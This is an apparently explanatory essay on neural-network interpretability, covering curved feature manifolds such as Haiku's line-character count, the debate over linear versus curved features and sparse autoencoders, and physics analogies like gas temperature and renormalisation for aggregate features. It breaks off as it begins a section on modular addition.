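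When ordinary prose was wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line at every width. In one prompt, the width is 50 and the current line has reached 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", it would fit on the current line.

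In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that depend smoothly on the number of characters since the last line break. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two latents are active for most counts, and those for higher counts have wider ranges. Their overlapping ranges resemble those of the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

They then averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. An ordinary linear probe would not have revealed the curve. It predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. A linear probe can also predict the count well from a curve that moves steadily in one direction as it winds.

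Two interventions showed that the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. Removing it greatly increased the model's prediction error when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the true character count and added the average for another count, in three early layers and on the last two tokens. The model's line-break prediction changed with the substituted count, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

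### Why the curve ripples

A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between storing 150 counts along a single direction and giving each count its own perpendicular direction. If neighbouring counts must be a fixed distance apart to be distinguishable, a single direction requires the vector for 150 to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. But language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard length. With 150 perpendicular directions, every count would be easy to distinguish, but the count would take up far too much of the activation space.

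An idealised version shows what the extra dimensions add. Let the values lie on a circle, each with an angle θ, and compare two ways of storing them. The first uses the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ). The second uses five:

(1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

All these vectors have length 1. When the angles of two values differ by Δ, their vectors have cosine similarity cos Δ in the first case and (1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ)/5 in the second.

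| Difference in angle | Similarity in 2 dimensions | Similarity in 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 108° | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.20 |

Similarity falls faster in five dimensions, so nearby values are easier to tell apart. It then becomes negative and rises again on the far side of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and it appears as ripples in three-dimensional pictures of the curve. They found the same pattern in Haiku's average activations, in the directions of the latents and in probes for individual counts.

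Suppose we want each value to be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to all others. We can write these desired similarities as a sum of waves. Keeping only the largest few waves gives the closest approximation possible in that many dimensions, and dropping the rest produces the ripples. This account is only approximate for Haiku, because its character counts run from a beginning to an end instead of around a circle and are unevenly spaced. But a curve built from such waves explains at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice with the same number of dimensions.

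### How attention heads build the curve

The model has to compute the character count before it can use it. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, do most of this computation. A head scores earlier tokens for relevance, takes an average of their information weighted by those scores, and applies a linear transformation to the result.

In Haiku's first layer, the output of each important head lies almost on a straight line. Adding these outputs produces the curve. Suppose one head's output moves from 0 to 1 in direction a over the first 20 characters and then stays there, while a second head's output moves from 0 to 1 in direction b over the next 20. The sum goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), so it bends even though each head's output stays on a straight line.

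The real heads divide the line in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that attends to the last line break for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the line break, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 and weighs against counts of 30 to 80. Its attention leaves the line break completely only after at least eight or so tokens, so its output then favours a count of about 40. The head adjusts this estimate depending on whether the recent tokens are long or short. Other heads switch at different distances from the line break.

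Five heads in the first layer together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93. Adding heads in the second layer, for a total of 11, raises this to 0.97. The second-layer heads receive activations that are already curved, so their outputs can be curved too.

### Detecting the end of the line

The model must also compare the count with the line's width, which it stores on the tokens for line breaks, along a second curve. Certain attention heads do this by transforming the count and the width linearly and taking the dot product of the results. If each quantity were a single number, this would amount to multiplying the count by the width, and the product would keep growing as the line got longer, without peaking where the two match.

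On a curve, the same operation can detect a match. In the idealised version above, a linear transformation can move every point along the curve by a fixed angle s if it rotates the cos θ and sin θ coordinates by s and the cos 2θ and sin 2θ coordinates by 2s. If a head moves the count forward by the equivalent of five characters, the dot product of the shifted count with the width is largest when five characters remain.

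Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that transform the vectors for character counts and line widths so that they align. Before the transformation, the count and width vectors have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and they match best when the count equals the width. Inside a boundary head, the similarity reaches almost 1, and the best match is a count slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

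One boundary head is not enough to determine the distance to the limit, because its output can be similar at different distances. The first head the researchers studied could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Several heads with different offsets together produce a two-dimensional curve on which all the relevant distances are well separated. When the researchers replaced the estimate of remaining characters in the "aluminum" prompt, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

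Later in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the expected next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues applied such a boundary to real text, it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

They also used their account to predict an error. Some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model no longer reliably predicted a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect and left a line break as the top prediction, but a few, mostly from code, had a much larger effect.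 Pairs that attracted more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted the prediction more.

### Ten latents or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, so we can specify a count either by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. Each latent covers a stretch of the curve, and blending neighbouring latents fills in the counts between them. Activations rebuilt from the ten latents follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

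The curve is not obviously a shorter description of the count alone, because we would still have to specify its path through six dimensions, and ten directions with a rule for blending them do that compactly. The curve shortens the description more when we describe what the model does with the count. Describing a boundary head would take up to 100 separate interactions if there were ten latents for the count and ten for the width, but using the curves reduces most of this to one number, the head's offset. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the discrete description a complexity tax.

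After finding one boundary head, the researchers also used the curve to predict, correctly, that there would be others, because a single head could not give the output enough curvature. The list of latents did not suggest this prediction.

But the latents contain information that the curve leaves out. Three of the dictionary's latents are active over about the same range, from roughly 20 to 45 characters. One responds at any line width, while the other two respond more strongly in certain cases, one on wide lines and one near the limit. The curve averages over lines of all widths, so it does not show these differences. The latents were also necessary for the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with only probes and interventions, and failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. For instance, they had not expected the model to store the width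 only on line breaks.

Dictionaries of three sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, so the count has a fairly stable discrete description as well as a continuous one. If the latents cut up the curve arbitrarily, we would expect the ranges to differ between dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the beginning of the line of text anchors the latents. A perfect circle has no beginning, so we could rotate a whole set of latents around it without making the fit any worse.

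### Whether curves contradict the linear view

Engels and colleagues present the circles as a challenge to the claim that all features are one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that curved structures are likely the right units for explaining a network's computations.

Chris Olah interprets the weekday circles differently in a July 2024 note written partly in response to them. He argues that "Toy Models of Superposition", which he co-wrote, conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Linear behaviour requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning. A weekday circle can meet both requirements, because a stronger representation of Monday points in the same direction as a weaker one, and the model can add either to the rest of the activation.

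On this reading, each point on the circle defines a ray that starts at zero, and the manifold is a continuous collection of one-dimensional features. A probe or steering vector for one fixed value, such as Monday, still uses a direction. The GPT-2 results fit this reading, since the weekday group varied most in intensity, which makes the whole shape more like a cone than a circle. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this broader sense, because they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, so the two sides differ little about the facts.

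They differ more about what to count. No ray on a continuous circle is special, so treating each ray as a feature gives infinitely many features. Olah suggests that one multidimensional feature may be a more natural description if the representation is continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something similar with "very late on Monday".

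Peng and colleagues argue that their atomic features can also produce curves, if the atoms' strengths vary together. To test this, they took a Gemini embedding model's vectors for all 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" and selected 12 month-related latents from their largest dictionary. They plotted only how strongly each latent was active, ignoring its direction, and the plot still showed the geometric structure of the calendar. The strengths of eight colour latents likewise showed the geometric structure of 374 colours written as hex codes. These latents also responded to the colours' names and to paintings.

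This result shows that a curve is compatible with a list of discrete features, but is weak evidence that the discrete features are more fundamental. Any latents that cover neighbouring, overlapping stretches of a curve will have activations that trace its shape. The latents for the character count would pass the same test. Peng and colleagues also chose the latents by inspection, so the result does not show how often a small set would be enough.

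The character count may also conflict with their postulate that no small set of atomic directions cancels out or nearly does so. Any seven directions in a six-dimensional space can be combined to cancel. The postulate covers sets of up to twice as many atoms as an activation can contain, so if the ten count latents were atoms and lay in the six-dimensional subspace, it would fail once an activation could contain four or more atoms. The subspace captures 95% of the variance, so the directions might not cancel exactly, but they would probably come close. A defender could reply that the real atoms are six or fewer directions whose strengths change together along the curve, and that the ten latents are mixtures of them. This would save the postulate, but the dictionary's stable and interpretable entries would then not be the atoms.

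### What sparse autoencoders do with a curve

Whether an SAE would find those few directions depends on how it handles curves. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. To illustrate them, suppose the weekday circle is centred at (2, 2), so both coordinates are always positive.

- In capture, two latents represent the two coordinates. Both are active for every day, and their strengths trace out the circle.
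- In shattering, each day has its own latent, and only one is active at a time.
- In dilution, many overlapping latents share the circle, several are active for each day, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In tests on artificial activations made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four latents at a time. The shapes shattered when the SAEs could use fewer latents and became diluted when they could use more.

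Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to rebuild each known manifold. It took far more latents than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so they concluded that current SAEs dilute manifolds. To represent years, most of the SAEs used some latents for the last digit, each active for every tenth year, and others for the decade. This resembles the property list for coloured shapes, because a decade and a digit together identify a year. The discrete description is reasonable, but it obscures that 1989 and 1990 are neighbours.

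Bhalla and colleagues argue that dilution and shattering explain several problems with SAEs. Strengthening a latent that covers one stretch of a curve can push the activation off the curve instead of along it, which would make steering unreliable. Different random seeds could also divide the same curve differently, which might explain unstable latents like those in GPT-2. But nobody has shown that most unstable latents belong to curves, and the latents for the character count are stable even though the count forms a curve.

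### Methods that look for manifolds directly

If an SAE has spread a manifold over many latents, researchers can try to put the group back together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the similarity of their directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this worked poorly for Llama's colours, weekdays and temperatures, because latents for different parts of a manifold can point in quite different directions. They had more success with a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each combination of active latents a probability proportional to

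exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, once the other latents are taken into account. Strong values of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold, since captured manifolds produce positive values and shattered ones negative values. Applied to the whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected one, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call this kind of repair a workaround, because many latents respond to several things and blur the groups.

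Another approach is to change the autoencoder. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use latents that depend on squares and products of the activation's coordinates. One such latent could compute

(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane of a circle. On a circle of radius 1 around zero, this equals cos² θ + sin² θ, which is 1 for every day of the week. A single latent can therefore detect the whole circle, and the position within its plane gives the day. In the language model Qwen 3.5, the method found latents for years and for words related to the United States, each with visible structure inside its subspace. Versions of the autoencoder with different assumptions learned different latents but recovered the same subspace. One limitation is that squares and products do not change when every coordinate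 changes sign, so these latents cannot distinguish an activation from its exact opposite.

When researchers already know which property they want to study, they can search for its curve with labelled examples. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict a fixed quantity, such as the year in which a song came out. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduced, also learns which functions of the year are easiest to predict. For an activation x and a year z, it chooses a function f and a reading direction w that minimise the average of

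(f(z) − w · x − b)²

while keeping f smooth and its variance fixed, so that it cannot simply be zero. It then looks for further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For a circle, the first two could be a sine and a cosine. Finally, a second regression finds the direction along which the model writes each function. Adding up the functions along their writing directions gives the curve.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Some of the learned functions were easier to predict from the activations than the year or the coordinates themselves. The curve for time separated the decades, and the surface for space separated many of the states. Steering along the time curve influenced the release years the model gave for famous works. The method assumes that the property is independent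 of everything else in the activation, but release dates are correlated with genre. Disco songs, for example, cluster in the 1970s, so part of the apparent time curve could reflect changing styles.

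## The temperature of a gas as a model for aggregate features

The curve for character counts lies in six dimensions of one layer's activations, so researchers could find it there and change it. Other quantities may have no such location. People who expect neural networks to have important large-scale quantities often cite the temperature of a gas, which thermometers measure and engineers rely on, although no single molecule has a temperature. How far this example supports them depends on what makes temperature a good variable and whether networks share those properties.

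### How a gas has a temperature

The temperature of a simple gas is proportional to the mean squared speed of its molecules. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, writes it as

T = ⅓ m⟨v²⟩ (1 ± 1/√N)

where m is the mass of a molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the mean squared speed and N is the number of molecules. The formula leaves out the Boltzmann constant, which only sets the units. The bracket gives the approximate size of random fluctuations. For independent molecules at equilibrium, the exact relative fluctuation is √(2/3N). It is about 8% for 100 molecules and less than one part in ten billion for 10²⁰. For one molecule it is 82%, so a single molecule's speed says little about the temperature of the gas it came from.

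The squares matter because the average force a molecule exerts on the walls of a container is proportional to the square of its speed. A molecule of mass m bouncing at speed u between two walls a distance L apart hits a given wall once every 2L/u seconds and transfers momentum 2mu each time, so its average force on that wall is mu²/L. A molecule that moves twice as fast hits twice as hard and twice as often. The total force is the sum over all the molecules, so it depends on their mean squared speed but not on which of them are fast. This leads to the ideal gas law, PV = NT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature and has no terms for individual molecules.

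Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* considers a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, whose total internal energy still fluctuates slightly. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the state of every molecule takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. About 87% of the information in the energy helps to predict the energy a millisecond later, whereas only half of the information in the molecular state helps to predict that state even a nanosecond later. The paper proposes that a coarse description emerges from a detailed one if a larger share of its information helps to predict its own future.

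### Averages that are directions and averages that are not

Suppose four molecules move along a line with velocities (1, −1, 1, −1), and four others have velocities (3, −3, 3, −3). The average velocity is 0 in both cases, but the mean squares are 1 and 9, so the second gas is hotter. If we treat each list as the activation of a layer with four neurons, the average velocity is a direction with a weight of ¼ on every neuron. The mean square is not a direction, because it involves squaring each neuron's output.

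A linear probe can tell these two activations apart, but it can't separate cold from hot once we include the same gases with all their velocities reversed. Reversing the velocities leaves the temperatures unchanged but flips the sign of every reading. For example, a probe that reads only the first neuron gives 1 for the cold gas and 3 for the hot one, then −1 and −3 for the reversed versions. Any linear probe that gives r for the cold gas gives 3r for the hot one, and −r and −3r for the reversed versions. The cold readings lie between the hot ones, or all four are zero, so no threshold separates cold from hot.

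The plain average is also physically meaningful, as the wind velocity of the gas. A gas with velocities (5, 3, 5, 3) has an average velocity of 4 and the same spread around its average as the first gas. Temperature depends only on speeds relative to the gas as a whole, so the two gases have the same temperature, but this one is moving as a wind. The wind velocity is a linear aggregate and the temperature is a nonlinear one, although both depend equally on every molecule.

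An aggregate over one layer can therefore involve many neurons, as most directions do, and still be consistent with the linear representation hypothesis. It challenges the hypothesis if it is nonlinear, if it extends over several layers or words, or if no later computation uses it.

A nonlinear aggregate may become linear one layer later. Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, since ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v) = |v|. The outputs of eight such neurons would add up to 4 for the cold gas and 12 for the hot one, whichever way the molecules were moving. With more neurons, a layer could approximate the squares, and the temperature would then be roughly a direction in that layer. Many language models compute the mean square of their activations to rescale them to a standard length, but they divide by its square root, so the mean square can't be recovered from the rescaled activations.

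A researcher could join the activations of several layers into one long vector and treat a sum over those layers as a direction in the space of such vectors. But if no part of the network receives the joined vector, the direction is only a convenience for the researcher. The same is true of an average over all the words of a response.

Some aggregates may predict what a network does even though no neuron, attention head or other part of the network uses them. Temperature is like this in a gas, where each molecule responds only to what it collides with. If a network had such a quantity, a probe could find it and predict behaviour from it, but only an intervention could show whether it affects the output.

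### Three tests for a macroscopic variable

A macroscopic variable is a coarse-grained quantity that describes a system as a whole. The ideas of coarse-graining and emergence supply the first two tests for a good one, and research on causation adds a third:

- The variable is many-to-one, so that many detailed states share each of its values.
- It is predictive, so that its value is enough to forecast the outcome of interest without the detail.
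- It is unambiguous, so that every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on that outcome.

Almost any sum or average is many-to-one. Requiring a quantity to predict something is a stricter test, but only if we specify what it must predict. Shalizi and Moore point out that we could put all possible states of a gas into a single macrostate and correctly predict that the gas will still be in it tomorrow.

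Their solution starts from a choice of observations and groups together histories of a system that lead to the same probabilities for all future observations. These groups, which they call causal states, are the coarsest description that loses no predictive information. They can be finer than the current observations. For example, a magnet's response to a field depends on the fields applied to it before, so predicting the response requires measuring the magnetisation as well as the present field. Causal states can also be coarser than the current observations. If we measured the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, no measurement would help us predict the next, so we would have no reason to distinguish between their values.

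One objection to coarse-graining is that it depends on the observer and so describes our interests instead of the system. Different people can group the states of a gas differently, and physics has well-tested theories at several levels of detail. But a purely subjective account has trouble explaining why entropy, a measure of disorder, increases when ice melts. If entropy measured only an observer's ignorance, ice would melt because the observer knew less about it, but ice melts regardless of what anyone knows. Shalizi and Moore conclude that the choice of observations is subjective, but that the system's dynamics then determine the right way to group its states.

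The same procedure works for a network. Suppose we want to predict whether a model will refuse a request. Two activations of a layer belong in the same group if the later layers produce the same probability of refusal from both. Once we have chosen the outcome to predict, the weights determine the groups.

### Total cholesterol and ambiguous interventions

A variable can predict well when we only observe a system but fail when we intervene on it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL, which tends to prevent heart disease, and LDL, which tends to cause it. Spirtes and Scheines invented the probabilities below, and a second version of the example in which only the total matters.

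| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease | Probability if only the total matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first version, a drug that sets total cholesterol to medium produces a probability of heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which kind of cholesterol it leaves high. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. Observation would not resolve the ambiguity. In their imaginary population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease, a rate that neither drug would produce. A randomised trial of one drug would give a definite answer, but its data would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have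 the opposite effect on heart disease.

Something similar happened in research on cholesterol and heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes trials in which scientists assigned patients to different diets to change their total cholesterol. Some trials found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. According to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), there may be no valid causal diagram with only these two variables, whichever one we treat as the cause.

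In the second version, every way of setting the total to medium gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the total passes the test for that disease. It still fails for another disease in the example, which has a probability of 0.9 with high HDL and 0.2 with low HDL. Whether a variable is ambiguous can therefore depend on the outcome.

Plain averages can leave it unclear which quantity is the cause. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes four variables, X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂, in which X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂. Raising the average of the Xs changes the average of the Ys if we do it through X₁, but the same increase made through X₂ has no effect on the Ys. Raising the average of the Ys through Y₂ also changes the average of the Xs, so either average can appear to cause the other.

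For linear systems we can say exactly when the problem disappears. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, consider an aggregate A and an outcome Y that are both weighted sums of the same components, apart from other influences on Y:

A = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …

Y = β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …

To raise A by 1, we change the components by amounts d₁, d₂ and so on, chosen so that α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … = 1. The outcome Y then changes by β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, which generally depends on the amounts we chose. This change is the same for every choice only if the βs are proportional to the αs, in which case the components affect Y only through A. Tsao and colleagues stress that any causal claim about an aggregate assumes a particular way of changing its components, even if nobody states it.

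This applies to steering. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network uses the total activation of three neurons, but the next layer actually reads the dog direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Adding 1 to every neuron raises the total by 3 and the dog reading by 1.4. Because this effect is reproducible, the researcher may take it as confirmation. But adding all 3 to the first neuron raises the dog reading by 1.8, and adding all 3 to the second doesn't change it. The researcher would discover the mistake by raising the total in several ways, but not by repeating the original experiment.

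Few aggregates will pass this test for every conceivable intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) offers a way to relax it. Researchers specify how they will carry out each high-level intervention at the lower level, then measure the error for those interventions alone. Total cholesterol is a reasonable variable if doctors prescribe only diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL. For a network, researchers might allow only changes that result in activations that real inputs could produce. Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm, also depends on matching interventions at two levels.

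Temperature counts as an aggregate feature because collisions between molecules erase most traces of how we set it. Whether we warm a sealed container of gas with a flame or an electric heater, the molecules soon exchange enough energy for their speeds to follow the same distribution. Before that happens, a gas with one hot corner has no single temperature. A network has no equivalent of these collisions. An activation passes through a fixed number of layers, and differences between two activations with the same total disappear only if the weights remove them.

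There is also no general reason why neurons should count equally. The molecules of a pure gas are alike, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that learning adjusts each component of a network individually. They call emergence in physics "knowledge-out", because complex behaviour comes from simple parts, and emergence in systems that learn or evolve "knowledge-in", because structure comes from a complex environment. They accept that a trained system can have coarse quantities that make the detail unnecessary. But the argument from many identical parts that works for a gas does not show that a trained system has such quantities.

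### Natural latents

Even if a macroscopic variable passes all three tests, someone else might describe the same system with different ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two such descriptions must agree. Here a latent is an unobserved variable that helps to explain observations, which is different from an entry in an SAE's dictionary. They call a latent natural over two or more parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

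- Mediation means that once we know the latent, the parts are statistically independent.
- Redundancy means that we can work out the latent from any one of the parts.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which measures the average energy of its molecules, is approximately a natural latent over well-separated chunks of the gas. We can estimate it from any one chunk, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the remaining details of another. The chunks have to be large, because 100 molecules give the temperature only to within about 8%.

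Wentworth and Lorell proved that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Roughly, if two parts each contain a piece of information, they share it, and the mediating variable must contain everything they share. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other, so they contain the same information in different forms. It also follows that if two people make the same predictions about a gas, and each has variables that fully explain how its parts are related, each could calculate the average energy from their own variables.

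They also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. A full description of either part can always serve as the explanatory variable. A latent that we can calculate from every explanatory variable must therefore be calculable from each part alone, which is redundancy.

The results hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats the procedure. The two batches nearly always agree, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

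Researchers would like a uniqueness result of this kind for features, but this one has three limitations. A system may have no interesting natural latent. The result also assumes that both people divide the system into the same parts, and it is unclear whether the parts of a network should be neurons, layers or words. Finally, neither condition tests whether the network uses the variable. Suppose four neurons switch on and off independently, each with a probability of one half, and the network's answer depends on whether an even number of them are on. Knowing the states of two of the neurons does not help predict whether the total is even, so whether the total is even fails redundancy even though it controls the answer. Conversely, the topic of a long document may be a natural latent over its chapters whether or not a particular model represents it.

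### Renormalisation and effective features

Physicists use renormalisation to find out systematically which details matter at large scales. It replaces a system with a coarser version of itself, rescales the result so that the two are comparable, and repeats the process. Rizi illustrates the coarse-graining with a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The first step replaces each block of four magnets with a single magnet that points the way most of them do, and the next step does the same to the new grid.

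An even simpler system is a long list of independent random numbers from the same distribution. At each step, we add neighbouring numbers in pairs and divide each sum by √2, which keeps the variance constant.

| Property of the distribution | Effect of one step | Effect of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | multiplied by 1.41 | multiplied by 1,024 |
| Variance | none | none |
| Skewness (how lopsided it is) | divided by 1.41 | divided by 1,024 |

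Physicists call a property relevant if it grows under this procedure, marginal if it stays the same and irrelevant if it shrinks. After 20 steps, each number combines about a million of the original ones, and the distribution is close to a normal curve, which is completely described by its mean and variance. Many different starting distributions end up with this shape. Physicists call this convergence universality, and it is one reason large-scale laws can leave out small-scale detail.

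*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* proposes a similar procedure for networks. A researcher would supply a set of features, a scale that runs from fine to coarse, a cutoff on that scale, and the behaviours to preserve, with an acceptable error for each. The procedure would return a smaller set of "effective features", ranked by relevance, and a limit on how much the discarded components can affect the chosen behaviours. The paper uses "separation of scales" to mean that such a limit holds. An SAE's reconstruction error doesn't provide this limit, because a small error in the activations can still have a large effect on the output.

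Some networks seem to have suitable scales. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in stages. It determines the overall composition at high noise levels and adds textures and edges at lower ones, so the noise level orders features from coarse to fine. In text, topic and emotional tone persist for long stretches, while grammatical roles change from word to word. Feature splitting in SAEs also looks like an increase in resolution, but the researcher sets the dictionary's size, which may not correspond to any scale in the network.

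The difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that networks do not come with a scale or a notion of distance. Magnets on a grid interact mostly with their neighbours, so a physicist knows which ones to group. Neurons in an ordinary hidden layer have no neighbours, because reordering them together with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. "Nearby" could refer to positions in a text, related items in the data or similar activations, and a network may have several scales at once. If researchers group the wrong things, the coarse description could be harder to understand than the original. They also don't know how to rescale, because the numbers in a network lack the units, such as metres, that guide physicists.

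Another risk is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks at every step but still has a decisive effect at large scales. A procedure that ranked features by how fast they grew would discard it. The paper therefore recommends choosing carefully which behaviours to preserve, but this only protects against effects that someone thought to include. So far the proposal is a research programme that leaves its two main goals to future work. These are a toy model in which researchers can study renormalisation as Elhage and colleagues studied superposition, and a general tool to succeed SAEs.

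### The top-down case

Others would start from large-scale properties without waiting for such a theory. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models are complex systems, with so many weakly interacting parts that explanations should begin at a higher level. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The commentary also notes that Google DeepMind took months to find a group of neurons involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and that those neurons did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. SAEs later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

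The commentary recommends representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens those patterns to change a model's behaviour. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and harder to attack, among other things. A common version compares a layer's activations on contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements, and extracts the direction that best separates the two sets. Such a direction is an aggregate like the wind, not like the temperature, so the method's successes are compatible with the linear view. The method is top-down because it starts from a trait such as honesty, but it may find an ordinary direction.

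The general arguments are less convincing than the practical results. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which the commentary presents as evidence that organisation matters more than individual components. This shows that models can do without some layers, but it doesn't identify a large-scale quantity that would predict their behaviour. The commentary also argues that a model of several terabytes probably can't be compressed into a one-paragraph explanation. A description in a few macroscopic variables would be even shorter, so the same argument counts against it, unless it is meant to answer fewer questions, as in thermodynamics, which succeeds partly because it doesn't predict the positions of individual molecules.

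Safety is a harder case because the questions that matter may concern rare events. AI Frontiers objects that mechanistic explanations compress away edge cases, where risks often arise. Averages lose edge cases too. *Interpretability through two lenses* is an essay whose author hopes for something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. A reader commented that if a one-sentence rhyme can get past a model's safeguards, a single variable averaged over millions of parameters will miss it. The reader would value a variable only if people can steer it easily and predictably, which is close to the requirement that interventions be unambiguous. The essay's author replied that the second law was meant to illustrate a general guiding principle, and that work on individual features and circuits is still useful.

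How much information an aggregate loses depends on which aggregate we choose. Suppose 10,000 neurons vary independently, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their average typically fluctuates by about 0.01. If one neuron jumps from 1 to 101, the average rises by 0.01, too little to distinguish from noise. But the mean square rises from about 2 to about 3, far more than it would by chance.

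But a dangerous change can occur without an extreme value. Suppose one neuron outputs 0 and another outputs 2, and they swap values. Every aggregate that treats the neurons alike, including the average, the mean square and the maximum, stays the same. Yet if one of the two neurons controls whether the model refuses a harmful request, the swap could completely change the answer. In a gas, by contrast, swapping the velocities of two identical molecules has no effect on the pressure, now or later.

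Separation of scales is meant to rule out such cases by limiting the effect of every change to the discarded detail, including unusual changes. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes a strict limit as ideal but a probabilistic one as more realistic. A limit that holds with high probability could still fail on the rare inputs that worry safety researchers.

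## Modular addition as a quantity computed by many neurons together

Researchers have a better chance of finding out whether a network uses an aggregate quantity in its computation when the network is small, because they can try to reconstruct its entire algorithm. The standard example is a network that adds two numbers modulo a prime p, meaning it outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. The network's key intermediate quantity is spread over many neurons rather than stored in any single one.

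### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used in language models, to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network does with products:

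cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

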